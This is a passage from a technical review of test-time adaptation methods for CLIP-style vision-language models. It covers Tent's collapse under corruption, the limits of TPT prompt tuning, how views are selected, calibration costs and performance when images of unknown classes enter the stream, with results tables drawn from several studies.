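The second proposition concerns the entropy step. If every image in the batch ranks $k^*$ first and the mean entropy is $L$, then

$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge e^{-L}$$

The entropy $H$ of an image's prediction is the average of $-\log p_k$, weighted by the probabilities $p_k$. None of the values being averaged is smaller than $-\log$ of the largest probability, so the largest probability is at least $e^{-H}$. The exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the batch average of $e^{-H}$ is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the batch average of $H$. Since every image has the same leading class, that class's average probability over the batch is also at least $e^{-L}$.

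When the loss is 1.0, the average probability of $k^*$ is at least 0.37, and when the loss is 0.1, it is at least 0.90. If Tent pushed the loss towards zero on such a batch, the model would end up certain of $k^*$ on every image.

This result depends on the same strong condition, that all the images already share a leading class. An entropy step raises the top logit most, so images that share a leading class will continue to share it. Without that condition, a low loss doesn't imply collapse, since a model certain of the right answer on every image also has zero entropy. This result alone therefore doesn't explain collapse from a 43.7% start.

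A simple two-class example, which is not in their paper, suggests one explanation. Suppose that CLIP gives "cat" 73% on six images and "dog" 73% on the other four, so the logit gap is 1 towards the predicted class on every image. Suppose also that the images' features are so similar that an update can only shift the gap by the same amount on all ten. At first, the entropy gradient from each cat image pushes the shift towards "cat" with a magnitude of about 0.197, and each dog image pushes equally hard towards "dog". The average push is 0.039 towards "cat". As the shift grows, the dog images become less certain and eventually flip to "cat", after which they push towards "cat" as well.

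If CLIP instead starts at 95% confidence on each image, the gap is 3 in either direction, and the majority moves it by only about 0.36 before the two forces balance. The four dog images keep their label at about 93% confidence. In this example, a small majority can take over a batch whose predictions are close together but not one whose predictions are well separated. Tent has many parameters and can move images apart as well as together, so the example shows only that collapse can happen even when the images don't agree at the start.

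### Compression and collapse in seven models

Kang and Guo ran Tent on seven models that match images with text as CLIP does. They used all 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest severity and reset the model before each corruption type. They count a run as a collapse if the model gives more than half of the images the same label, although each class makes up only 10% of them. MetaCLIP differs from CLIP in its training data and EVA-CLIP in its training recipe. ConvNeXt-CLIP, RN50 and RN101 have convolutional image encoders. The last three columns are averages over only the corruptions on which Tent collapsed.

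| Model | Mean cosine, clean images | Collapses out of 15 | Mean cosine, before → after Tent | Share of top class after Tent (%) | Accuracy, zero-shot → Tent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.789 | 4 | 0.907 → 0.925 | 80.1 | 43.7 → 23.1 |
| SigLIP | 0.713 | 6 | 0.868 → 0.895 | 76.9 | 40.6 → 26.4 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.704 | 0 | none | none | none |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.431 | 1 | 0.698 → 0.930 | 60.7 | 73.8 → 44.2 |
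| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 0.457 | 11 | 0.679 → 0.891 | 72.8 | 58.8 → 31.4 |
| CLIP RN50 | 0.786 | 15 | 0.879 → 0.933 | 95.8 | 35.1 → 12.1 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.852 | 15 | 0.912 → 0.978 | 94.6 | 42.5 → 13.0 |

Corruption raised the mean cosine similarity between image features in all 105 combinations of model and corruption, and Tent collapsed in 52 of them. Minimising entropy compressed the features further in the collapsed runs but spread them out in most of the others. On the 11 corruptions where CLIP ViT-B/16 didn't collapse, Tent lowered the mean cosine similarity from 0.844 to 0.601, which is below the level for clean images.

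Within CLIP ViT-B/16, the corruptions with more compression lead to collapse. Judging by the accuracies, these are the three noise types and glass blur. Across models, the level of compression doesn't reliably predict collapse. ConvNeXt-CLIP collapses at an average cosine of 0.679, while MetaCLIP never collapses at 0.792. The increase in cosine over clean images doesn't predict collapse either, since EVA-CLIP avoids collapse on 14 corruptions with an average increase of 0.18, but RN101 collapses after an increase of 0.06. High starting accuracy doesn't always protect a model. EVA-CLIP fell from 73.8% to 44.2% on the one corruption where it collapsed.

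MetaCLIP has the same type of image encoder as CLIP ViT-B/16, yet Tent raises its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.94% to 84.50%. Whether entropy minimisation works can evidently depend on the training data.

Some of the collapses may be due to the experimental settings. Of the 52 collapses, 41 occurred on the three convolutional models, and Kang and Guo didn't retune the methods for each model. On the two ResNet models, they also kept the batch statistics stored during training, so those results reflect the entropy step without the recomputed statistics that brought most of Tent's original benefit.

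A comparison with an ordinary classifier suggests that Tent doesn't always collapse when predictions are concentrated on one class. Kang and Guo found that a ConvNeXt classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 put 25% of its predictions in its most-predicted class on corrupted images, up from 10%. Tent lowered that share to 20% and raised accuracy from 69.11% to 81.85%. This classifier differs from ConvNeXt-CLIP in its training as well as its lack of a text encoder, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the result.

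### Confident errors

Collapse also affects the model's confidence. In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) tested Tent with CLIP ViT-B/16 on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. Average accuracy was 25.2%, against 24.5% for zero-shot CLIP, and the wrong predictions were concentrated above 0.95 confidence. The calibration error was 0.400, and the model was overconfident almost throughout, so its average confidence must have been around 65%.

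A user who trusted high-confidence predictions would therefore be badly misled. The calibration comparison doesn't show how much of this overconfidence is due to Tent, because it covers Tent and several additions to it but not unadapted CLIP. Corruption may already have made the model overconfident.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to a "modality bias" in CLIP. They argue that because CLIP learned to match images to text, its image encoder moves a distorted image towards the nearest class description with high confidence, even though that description is often the wrong one. Tent then uses that prediction as its target. On CIFAR-10-C, they found that about a quarter of Tent's predictions were for a single class. The similarity between images and their correct class descriptions also declined during adaptation.

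Their experiments support the feedback loop better than they support its supposed origin in text. Combining CLIP with an image-only model lowered the calibration error from 0.400 to 0.210. This is consistent with the modality-bias account, but averaging two models can improve calibration for other reasons. The error fell to 0.101 when they used CLIP alone, changed the loss to reward varied predictions, and excluded the least reliable images from the entropy term, which suggests that much of the overconfidence comes from Tent's objective.

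Another of their tests gives more direct evidence that concentrated predictions cause the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, adding only a reward for varied predictions to Tent's loss function raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 74.4%.

### Why Tent can collapse and still gain on average

Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is slightly higher than zero-shot CLIP's in TTABC and in both of the newer studies. These averages hide large losses on noise. Kang and Guo report the following accuracies, in per cent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 before and after Tent:

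| Benchmark | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.68 → 23.96 | 63.55 → 65.50 | 76.48 → 84.81 | 55.81 → 64.34 | 61.16 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 22.10 → 8.05 | 38.42 → 41.89 | 49.17 → 51.72 | 30.03 → 42.71 | 35.79 → 37.96 |
| ImageNet-C | 11.92 → 6.09 | 21.41 → 23.88 | 38.07 → 38.99 | 23.54 → 26.88 | 24.52 → 25.15 |

Tent cuts accuracy on noise by about half or more and improves it on every other corruption group. Noise accounts for three of the 15 corruption types, so the gains on the other 12 outweigh the losses. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet-C results, the largest gain is on reduced contrast, where accuracy rises from 17.3% to 22.5%.

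The average gains are also less certain than the losses on noise. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent gains 0.87 points, which is less than the standard deviation of its score across random seeds (0.95 points), though its mean score over three seeds is somewhat higher, at 63.06%.

On ImageNet-C, the Tent scores in the two newer papers agree to within about a tenth of a point on each noise type. Both papers follow the published set-up of an earlier method, BATCLIP, so together their results provide little more evidence than one experiment would.

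TTABC found a larger average gain for Tent, 1.43 points. Its batches of 64 images and its severity level match those of the newer studies, so neither explains the difference. The learning rate or the choice of layers might, but nobody has varied these settings one at a time. TTABC used a learning rate of 0.0001, and smaller steps shift predictions towards a favoured class more slowly. Kang and Guo give a rate of 0.0005 for their own method on ImageNet-C but don't state the one they used for Tent. Kim and colleagues adapt the text encoder as well as the image encoder, which also moves the class vectors.

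Kang and Guo found that Tent performed worse than zero-shot CLIP on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at the second of five severity levels and above. Tent can therefore do harm at noise levels well below the one most benchmarks report.

Natural shifts don't seem to cause the same failure. In figures that Kim and colleagues take from the Mint paper, Tent raises accuracy from 72.7% to 77.0% on ImageNet-R and from 49.2% to 51.9% on ImageNet-A. TTABC also reports a gain, but a smaller one, averaging 0.35 points.

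### How updates add up

Collapse builds up over successive updates, because each one starts from the parameters left by the previous one. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, Kang and Guo found that as Tent adapted, the features became more similar and Tent assigned more and more images to one class, until it assigned every image to that class. This happened within 50 updates, since a run over one corruption type has 10,000 images in batches of 200.

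Tent's accuracy drops much further when the model is not reset between corruption types. When Kang and Guo ran the 15 corruptions one after another, its average accuracy fell from 62.03% to 10.40% on CIFAR-10-C, close to chance, and from 37.96% to 1.49% on CIFAR-100-C. The usual sequence starts with the three noise types, so the model adapts to the most harmful images first, and the damage persists through the remaining corruptions.

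Kim and colleagues report a very different score for Tent without resets on CIFAR-10-C, 61.4%. Their settings must have changed between experiments. Gaussian noise comes first in the sequence, so later resets can't affect the score on it, yet Tent scores 15.4% on it in their table with resets and 37.3% in their table without them. The 37.3% is almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's 37.9%, which suggests that Tent barely changed the model in that run.

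Their ImageNet-C run without resets is also puzzling. Tent falls to 0.3% and 0.2% on the second and third noise types but returns to 19.5% on the next corruption and reaches 52.8% on brightness. A collapsed model has almost no entropy left to reduce, so it is hard to see how Tent alone would recover. Kang and Guo's result fits the mechanism better, though it also comes from a single run.

The order of the images also matters. When Kang and Guo shuffled all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, Tent scored 58.95% on CIFAR-10-C, about two points below zero-shot CLIP. When they mixed in milder severities as well, it scored 79.69%, a gain of 5.5 points. Easier images seem to keep predictions from collapsing onto the favoured class, so a benchmark that presents one severe corruption at a time may overstate the danger for a camera whose conditions vary from picture to picture, and may understate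 it for a faulty sensor that never recovers.

Smaller batches mean more updates, each based on a less varied set of images. On a CIFAR-10-C stream, Tent would make 10,000 updates with a batch size of one, compared with 50 at a batch size of 200. It would also lose the safeguard that Wang and colleagues expected from sharing parameters across a batch.

More updates aren't harmful in themselves. Kang and Guo's own method, CAMA, adds a term that resists collapse. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 31.75% to 36.61% when they cut the batch size from 200 to 16, which raised the number of updates from 25 to 313.

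An older explanation, published by Shuaicheng Niu and colleagues in 2023, traces the collapse of entropy minimisation in ordinary image classifiers to individual updates on noisy test images that produce large gradients. Their method, SAR, skips unreliable images, looks for parameter values where small changes affect entropy less, and restores the original weights if the average entropy falls too low.

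Kang and Guo's results fit this explanation on some models. With CLIP ViT-B/16, SAR raises accuracy on CIFAR-10-C noise from 44.68% to 54.05%, while Tent lowers it to 23.96%. But on ConvNeXt-CLIP, SAR averages only 11.87% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with Tent's 41.49%. For every corruption, even a change in brightness, SAR gives at least 43% of the images a single label. On ImageNet-C, SAR's safety mechanism restored the original weights 11 times, and the model still scored only 1.58%.

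## Why does tuning a prompt on one image gain so little?

TPT's prompt update gains little because it mostly raises CLIP's confidence in the class already predicted from views of the image. Most of the benefit comes from making many views and discarding those with low-confidence predictions. The update carries part of that benefit into the final prediction, but it needs extra computation and makes CLIP's confidence scores less reliable.

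### Selection, averaging and the gradient step

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured what each of the three stages of this procedure contributes on ImageNet-A. They computed CLIP's features for 64 random crops of each image once and reused them in every comparison, changing one stage at a time. Selecting views by entropy contributed 18.94 percentage points, and averaging their predictions contributed 2.13. The gradient step contributed -0.03 points, which was not significantly different from making no update in a paired test.

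The 18.94-point gain from selection overstates the improvement over CLIP, because accuracy is poor when all the crops are used. Without selection, accuracy seems to have been about 40%, while CLIP scores 47.9% on the uncropped pictures. Selection therefore helps partly by discarding bad inputs that the method itself created. With selection, accuracy was about 59%, a net gain over CLIP of 11 or 12 points.

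The form of the gradient helps explain why the update adds nothing to this. Let $p_{jc}$ be the probability that view $j$ gives to class $c$, and let $\bar p$ be the average prediction over the set $S$ of kept views. Gradient descent on TPT's loss $L$ pushes the logit of class $c$ in view $j$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{jc}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c'} p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\,\log\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}$$

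Each term compares two classes and pushes towards the one with the higher average probability, since the logarithm is positive when $c$ is ahead of $c'$. The product $p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.25 for a view split evenly between the two classes, 0.0099 for a view at 99% and 1%, and zero for a view that is certain. TPT keeps the most confident views, which have the least influence on the update.

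Even when the gradient is weak, AdamW's first step moves the prompt about the same distance on every image, roughly a quarter of the length of one token's vector. The step is also poorly aimed. Individual logits moved in the direction implied by the gradient only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For this reason Sukumar and Thayasiyam treat the -0.03 as a measurement for one optimiser and one set of parameters, not as proof that the update is useless. They got a similar result with MEMO, an older method that updates network weights and doesn't select views. Its gradient step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of the 54 configurations they tried.

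The update doesn't necessarily make the views agree either, although Shu and colleagues described TPT's objective as one of consistency. TPT minimizes the entropy of the average prediction, which equals the average entropy of the individual views plus a measure of their disagreement, so the loss can fall while disagreement grows. Sukumar and Thayasiyam construct a case with three views and four classes in which one step slightly lowers the loss, from 1.0714 to 1.0699, and slightly raises the disagreement, from 0.3709 to 0.3714.

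Matteo Farina and colleagues had already argued in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that lowering the entropy of the averaged prediction rarely changes its top class. Their method, ZERO, therefore keeps TPT's views and confidence filter but drops the prompt update. Because augmentation makes CLIP overconfident, each view that passes the filter casts one vote for its top class, regardless of confidence.

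Voting across views can give a different answer from averaging their predictions. Suppose two views each give "cat" 55% and "dog" 45%, while a third gives "dog" 99%. The average prediction is 63% "dog", but "cat" wins the vote two to one.

### Original image or averaged views

In TTABC, Huang and colleagues found that TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 52.0% to 56.1% over 20 gradient steps. This seems to contradict the audit, because if the gradient step did nothing, repeating it shouldn't raise accuracy by four points.

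The audit probably takes TPT's final answer from the average of the kept views, while TTABC probably takes it from the test image itself, as the original TPT does. At TTABC's lowest learning rate, which hardly changes the prompt, TPT scored 48.1%, almost the same as unadapted CLIP. If TTABC had taken the answer from the averaged views, accuracy would have stayed well above CLIP's even with no update, since ZERO scores 56.1% on the same benchmark by voting among the views.

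On this reading, both results can be right. The update rarely changes the averaged prediction over the views, but it can change CLIP's prediction for the original image by bringing it closer to that average. One step gains 4.2 points over CLIP, about half of ZERO's 8.2. Accuracy then rises to 53.7% after two steps, 54.9% after five and 56.0% after ten, and levels off at almost exactly ZERO's score. The match could be a coincidence, because ZERO keeps 30% of the views in TTABC and TPT only 10%, but it is what one would expect if tuning gradually moved CLIP's prediction toward the averaged one.

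The different readout would also explain why the confidence filter matters so much more in the audit. In TTABC, TPT scored 49.1% with all the views and 52.0% with only the most confident tenth, a gain of about 3 points, compared with 19 in the audit. A bad crop directly affects an answer based on the average, but it can affect an answer from the original image only through a small change to the prompt.

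The two readouts disagree often enough to matter. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that after TPT's usual update, the class favoured by the augmented views differed from the class predicted for the original image in 20.9% of cases. They don't say which dataset this figure comes from, so we can't use it to calculate the gap on ImageNet-A. The audit and TTABC also used different optimisers and augmentations, so a direct test would need to change only the readout.

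Averaging the views can be less accurate than using the whole image. In the audit, the entropy-selected average scored about 63.5% across the ten fine-grained tasks, slightly below the 63.8% that TTABC reports for CLIP on whole images. It scored 86.0% on pets, against CLIP's 88.2%, and 39.4% on satellite images, against 42.0%. These comparisons are approximate because the audit sampled 2,000 images per dataset. They suggest that crops help most on the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A and can hurt when the whole picture shows the subject well.

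### What entropy misses about a view

Since most of the gain comes from selecting views, choosing them better could help more than improving the update. Sukumar and Thayasiyam call an error reducible if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the right class. Between 49% and 73% of errors were reducible. An oracle that kept the same number of views but chose them using the true labels would have raised accuracy from 61.5% to 83.4% on ImageNet-A and from 77.8% to 90.2% on ImageNet-R. No practical rule is likely to approach this upper limit, because some of the 64 views will give the right class by luck.

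The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well entropy ranks the views. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect view of the same image. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, entropy scored 0.788 over all images but only 0.503 on reducible errors, the images where a better choice of view could correct the answer. With ResNet-50, the figures were 0.738 and 0.501. Entropy is therefore informative overall, but it ranks views no better than chance on reducible errors.

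This comparison could be biased against entropy. The averaged prediction comes from confident views, so selecting images where it is wrong may also select images where confident views happen to be wrong together. To control for this, the researchers randomly split each image's views into two halves. They used one half to decide whether the image was a reducible error and measured the AUC only on the other. The split changed the results by at most 0.003 in all 12 runs.

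The split rules out an artefact from using the same views twice, but it can't remove the problem entirely because both halves come from the same image. If a background object attracts confident wrong predictions in one half, it will probably do so in the other, so selecting images using the first half will also select those on which entropy is misleading in the second. The low AUC shows where entropy fails, but it is partly a result of looking only at images where an entropy-based method had already failed.

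Even on these images, selecting by entropy reached 20.15% accuracy, slightly better than the 17.17% from random selection. The oracle reached 84.03%, so selecting by entropy achieved about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random selection.

Entropy doesn't capture which class a view favours. To test how much this matters, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two regression models to predict the probability a view gives to the true class. One received the view's class probabilities sorted by size, which hides the class names, and the other received them in a fixed class order. Selecting views with the second model gave higher accuracy in all 40 combinations of dataset and encoder, by 8.60 points on average. The gain ranged from about 1 point on ImageNet-V2 to 28 on human actions, both with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder.

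Class identity is useful, but it accounts for only part of the gap. The model given the class recovered 21.7% of the oracle's advantage, compared with 8.4% for the best model without it. Both models needed true labels for training, so neither could be used as a test-time method.

### Preferring larger crops

The augmentation code already records how much of the picture each view covers. This could help in choosing views, because small crops can miss the object. Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked each image's views by crop area as well as by entropy and kept those with the best weighted combination of the two ranks.

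Tuning a prompt on one image raised average accuracy across the 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. Accuracy improved on all but one dataset, Textures, where it fell by 0.8 points. Seven of the 14 gains were statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.7% on ImageNet-R, but only from 59.6% to 59.9% on ImageNet-A.

Much of the gain from larger crops may come from undoing harm done by small ones. Five of the seven significant gains were on fine-grained datasets (flowers, pets, food, satellite images and the object collection Caltech101), and on all five the entropy-selected average had scored below TTABC's figure for unadapted CLIP. Larger crops are closer to the whole image, so they may move the prediction back towards unadapted CLIP's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average already scored above CLIP on ImageNet-R and still improved.

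Sukumar and Thayasiyam don't claim to know why crop area helps. They wrote down two explanations before testing them, and both failed. On reducible errors, crop area had an AUC of 0.510, hardly better than entropy's 0.503.

The comparison also favours the new rule because its weight and the number of views it keeps were tuned for each dataset, while the entropy rule kept its published setting. The researchers chose these values on four fifths of the images and tested them on the remaining fifth, which prevents overfitting but still requires labels. They also report that the crop-area AUC predicts which datasets will benefit, with a rank correlation of 0.949. Calculating this AUC requires knowing which views are correct, so it needs labels too, although they call it label-free. A user without labels could apply the crop-area rule but couldn't tune it this way or calculate the AUC to predict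 whether it would help.

Changing the entropy formula also helps, but less than crop area does. Tsallis entropy, a variant with an adjustable exponent, averaged 63.6%, 0.6 points less than crop area. The researchers predicted that combining the two would gain 1.81 points, but it gained only 1.11, and in a stricter test the combination never beat the better of the two used alone.

### Votes on corrupted and attacked images

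ZERO takes less compute than TPT because it skips the prompt update, but it isn't more robust to corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, Huang and colleagues found that ZERO averaged 22.95% accuracy, compared with 25.51% for CLIP and 25.55% for TPT.

| Corruption | CLIP | TPT | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 13.25 | 8.86 | 3.78 |
| Shot noise | 14.16 | 9.63 | 4.49 |
| Impulse noise | 13.49 | 9.67 | 3.73 |
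| Motion blur | 24.47 | 24.85 | 19.54 |
| Brightness | 55.61 | 56.30 | 52.89 |
| Reduced contrast | 17.09 | 19.40 | 23.46 |

ZERO did worse than CLIP on 12 of the 15 corruption types, including every kind of noise, blur and weather. It gained on reduced contrast, pixelation and elastic distortion. TPT did worse than CLIP only on the three noise types. The difference may again come from which images each method uses for its final prediction. Every view contains the damage in the original picture, and AugMix adds more distortion. ZERO predicts directly from those views, while TPT uses them only to adjust the prompt and then predicts from the original image. This limits TPT's gains on ImageNet-A as well as its losses on blurred photographs.

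The order reverses on deliberately altered images. Sheng and colleagues attacked images from ImageNet and the ten fine-grained datasets using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the model's answer worse. They changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. CLIP's average accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell to 1.82%. TPT scored 1.92%, but MTA, which averages the views' features, scored 26.05%, and ZERO scored 37.68%.

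Methods that predict from many views did well on attacked images, but TPT, which tunes its prompt on many views and then predicts from the attacked image, did not. Cropping and blending probably disrupt pixel changes designed for one particular input. Sensor noise has no such pattern to disrupt, so cropping doesn't remove its effect. A method can therefore resist this kind of attack and still do worse than CLIP on an ordinary noisy photograph.

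ZERO's 37.68% probably also overstates its security, because it only measures how well ZERO resists attacks designed for plain CLIP. Sheng and colleagues attacked plain CLIP to make all the adversarial images, because many adaptation methods contain steps, such as voting, that gradients can't pass through. An attacker who knew about ZERO could look for changes that survive random cropping, for example by attacking many crops at once and replacing the vote with a smooth average.

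### The cost in confidence

TPT's update also makes CLIP overconfident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. With ResNet-50, Sheng and colleagues found that TPT raised this error from 6.07% to 16.44% on ImageNet and its four variants, and from 5.70% to 11.30% on fine-grained tasks. On ImageNet-A, it rose from 21.28% to 31.12%.

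Choi and colleagues traced the small gain to TPT's loss. Minimizing it lowered the entropy of wrong predictions by 0.44 on average, almost as much as the 0.50 for correct ones. On the texture dataset, TPT's average confidence in its wrong answers was 61%.

Overconfidence also makes it slightly harder to spot images that belong to none of the listed classes. Sheng and colleagues removed half the class names from each fine-grained dataset and tested whether confidence could separate images of the remaining classes from images of the removed ones. TPT lowered the average AUC from 66.20% to 64.60%, and AUC fell on all ten datasets.

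Most attempts to fix TPT's calibration keep the entropy loss and add a second term. Hee Suk Yoon and colleagues had linked a wider spread of class text vectors to better calibration, so their 2024 method, C-TPT, pushes the vectors further apart. O-TPT, from 2025, pushes them toward right angles to each other.

Choi and colleagues replace the loss instead. Their objective is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the views' averaged prediction $p_{\text{aug}}$ to the original image's prediction $p$:

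$$L = \sum_k p_{\text{aug}}^{(k)} \log \frac{p_{\text{aug}}^{(k)}}{p^{(k)}}$$

The new loss is zero when the two predictions match, even if both are uncertain, while TPT's loss reaches zero only when the averaged prediction is completely certain. The new loss also acts directly on the original image's prediction, which provides the final answer. It cuts the disagreement between the two predictions from 20.9% to 4.2%.

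Before averaging, the method divides each view's logits by a temperature of $10 - 9.9\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the view's highest class probability. A view at 50% confidence gets a temperature of about 5, which makes its prediction much less confident. Confidence increases only for views that start above about 91%.

The following results, in per cent, are for CLIP with ViT-B/16. The natural-shift columns exclude ImageNet itself.

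| Method | Fine-grained accuracy | Fine-grained calibration error | Natural-shift accuracy | Natural-shift calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.41 | 4.67 | 57.18 | 5.04 |
| TPT | 64.62 | 11.67 | 59.95 | 11.99 |
| C-TPT | 64.48 | 5.32 | 59.55 | 5.82 |
| O-TPT | 64.12 | 4.46 | 57.82 | 4.88 |
| Choi and colleagues | 65.71 | 3.65 | 59.64 | 3.55 |

In this comparison, C-TPT removes most of the added calibration error and loses little accuracy, though in TTABC it did worse than CLIP on natural shifts. O-TPT is better calibrated here but loses most of TPT's accuracy gain. The new loss has the lowest average calibration error and keeps nearly all of TPT's accuracy gain, but it is less successful on some datasets. Its calibration error on satellite images is 9.56%, still above CLIP's 7.40%, and it is barely more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch.

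A separate test of the method's components suggests that most of the improvement comes from changing the loss. On the fine-grained tasks, the new loss alone lowered calibration error from 9.80% to 6.18%, the rescaling alone lowered it to 8.70%, and the two together lowered it to 3.65%. The 9.80% starting point is lower than the 11.67% given for TPT in the main comparison, so part of the apparent advantage over TPT may come from differences in set-up.

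The method still relies on confident views being more reliable. The audit gives reason to doubt this for images that TPT gets wrong, and Choi and colleagues didn't test corrupted images, where confident views can be especially misleading.

### TPT without resets

Huang and colleagues also tested TPT without resetting its prompt after every image. They measured accuracy over successive blocks of 500 images, and it fell further the longer TPT went between resets. With no resets, accuracy was good in the first block, fell below 10% within four blocks, and ended near 3%.

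Steps that are nearly harmless on their own can therefore ruin the model when they accumulate. Huang's team attributes the decline to early mistakes that become part of the prompt and influence later updates, much as happens when Tent collapses. TPT's collapse shows that freezing both encoders doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because the prompt helps produce every class vector and a bad prompt can spoil the whole classifier.

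Resetting avoids the collapse but also discards anything useful that the prompt has learned. Two later methods, HisTPT and DynaPrompt, are designed to keep that information without causing collapse. HisTPT stores earlier prompts and uses them when tuning the next one, while DynaPrompt maintains several prompts at once. Both avoid collapse in the benchmarks, but neither beats TPT on average. HisTPT scores 57.07% on natural shifts in TTABC, slightly below unadapted CLIP. DynaPrompt with ResNet-50 scores 42.73% in the tests by Sheng and colleagues, about a point below TPT.

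## What happens when images of unknown classes enter the stream?

When some test images show none of the listed classes, Tent and TPT both usually do worse than zero-shot CLIP. Tent gradually becomes confident about the unknown images and stops rejecting them. This can halve its score when unknown images are common, although Tent often still helps when they make up only a quarter of the stream. TPT scores less than a point below CLIP on average. It also scores below CLIP when every image is known, so unknown images can't be the only cause.

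### Building streams with unknown images

Most of the evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who mixed the test images of one dataset with images from another that shares none of its classes. CLIP receives only the class names of the first dataset. Eleven datasets supply the known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, its four natural-shift sets, and collections of birds, cars, food and pets. Each is paired with four sources of unknown images, making 44 pairs. For the two CIFAR sets, the sources are house numbers (SVHN), two scene collections (LSUN and Places) and Texture. For the other nine, they are species photographs (iNaturalist), SUN, Places and Texture. In the main experiments, half of the images in each stream are unknown.

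A method has to either reject each image or assign it a class. To decide whether to reject an image, Cao's team uses the MCM score (the largest class probability), which Yifei Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022. The detector rejects the image if its score is below a threshold $\lambda$.

No single threshold suits every dataset, partly because the largest of 1,000 probabilities tends to be lower than the largest of ten. The benchmark therefore keeps the last 512 scores $S_i$ and sets the threshold where it splits them into the two tightest groups:

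$$\min_\lambda \; \operatorname{Var}\{S_i : S_i > \lambda\} + \operatorname{Var}\{S_i : S_i \le \lambda\}$$

The rule comes from earlier work on ordinary classifiers. It assumes that known and unknown images form two separate clusters of scores.

Tent and TPT update only on images the detector accepts, so accepting an image of an unknown class counts as an error and also changes the model.

### Scoring both decisions

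The benchmark reports three numbers. Acc_S is the share of known images that the method accepts and classifies correctly. Acc_N is the share of unknown images that it rejects. Acc_H is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Acc}_H = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Acc}_S \cdot \text{Acc}_N}{\text{Acc}_S + \text{Acc}_N}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. A method that accepts everything scores zero, however well it classifies the known images.

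On CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers, CLIP classifies 83.55% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly (Acc_S) and rejects 98.39% of the house numbers as unknown (Acc_N). The harmonic mean of the two (Acc_H) is 90.36%. Tent raises Acc_S to 87.18% but lowers Acc_N to 52.90%, so its Acc_H is only 65.85%. For every 10,000 images of each kind, Tent classifies 363 more CIFAR-10 images correctly than CLIP does, but it also gives a CIFAR-10 label to 4,549 more house numbers.

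Rejecting a known image counts as an error in Acc_S, so a method can raise its score by rejecting fewer images. Tent's higher Acc_S therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it distinguishes the known classes better. When Cao and colleagues put a trained detector called AdaND in front of the frozen CLIP classifier, Acc_S on the same stream was 89.46%. Frozen CLIP must classify at least that share of known images correctly, and its ordinary detector rejects some of the images it classifies correctly.

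The following table gives Acc_H, in per cent, averaged over the four unknown sources for each dataset. All results are for the ViT-B/16 encoder.

| Known classes | Zero-shot CLIP | Tent | TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.47 | 77.78 | 85.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.61 | 61.36 | 58.73 |
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 52.59 | 44.38 | 52.31 |
| Cars | 68.53 | 64.09 | 67.77 |
| Food | 87.07 | 71.90 | 86.73 |
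| Pets | 83.41 | 75.41 | 83.78 |
| ImageNet | 64.77 | 57.66 | 64.25 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.01 | 43.11 | 45.50 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.53 | 47.60 | 47.02 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.92 | 59.25 | 59.37 |
| ImageNet-R | 71.81 | 72.30 | 71.40 |

Averaged over the 11 datasets, CLIP scores 66.3%, TPT 65.7% and Tent 61.3%. TPT scores below CLIP more often than Tent does, but by much less. It beats CLIP on only three of the 44 pairs, all with pets as the known classes, while Tent beats CLIP on 16. Tent's worst loss comes when food photographs are mixed with species photographs. There, Tent rejects 25.09% of the unknown images and has an Acc_H of 37.70%, while CLIP rejects 94.76% and has an Acc_H of 87.11%.

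### Which images do the damage?

To test whether the unknown images cause these losses, Cao and colleagues ran each method on the same streams in three ways. In the first, the method learned only from images that truly belonged to known classes, which a real system couldn't identify. In the second, which is the normal procedure, it learned from the images the detector accepted. In the third, it learned from every image. The table shows average Acc_H with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, where CLIP scores 86.47%.

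| Images used for updates | Tent | TPT |
|---|---|---|
| Only truly known images | 89.34 | 88.20 |
| Images the detector accepts | 77.78 | 85.72 |
| All images | 69.41 | 80.92 |

The first and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether unknown images contribute to the updates. Those images lower Tent's score by 19.9 points. Filtering recovers 8.4 of those points, but Tent still scores well below CLIP. The second row is harder to interpret because the detector also rejects some known images that the first version could learn from.

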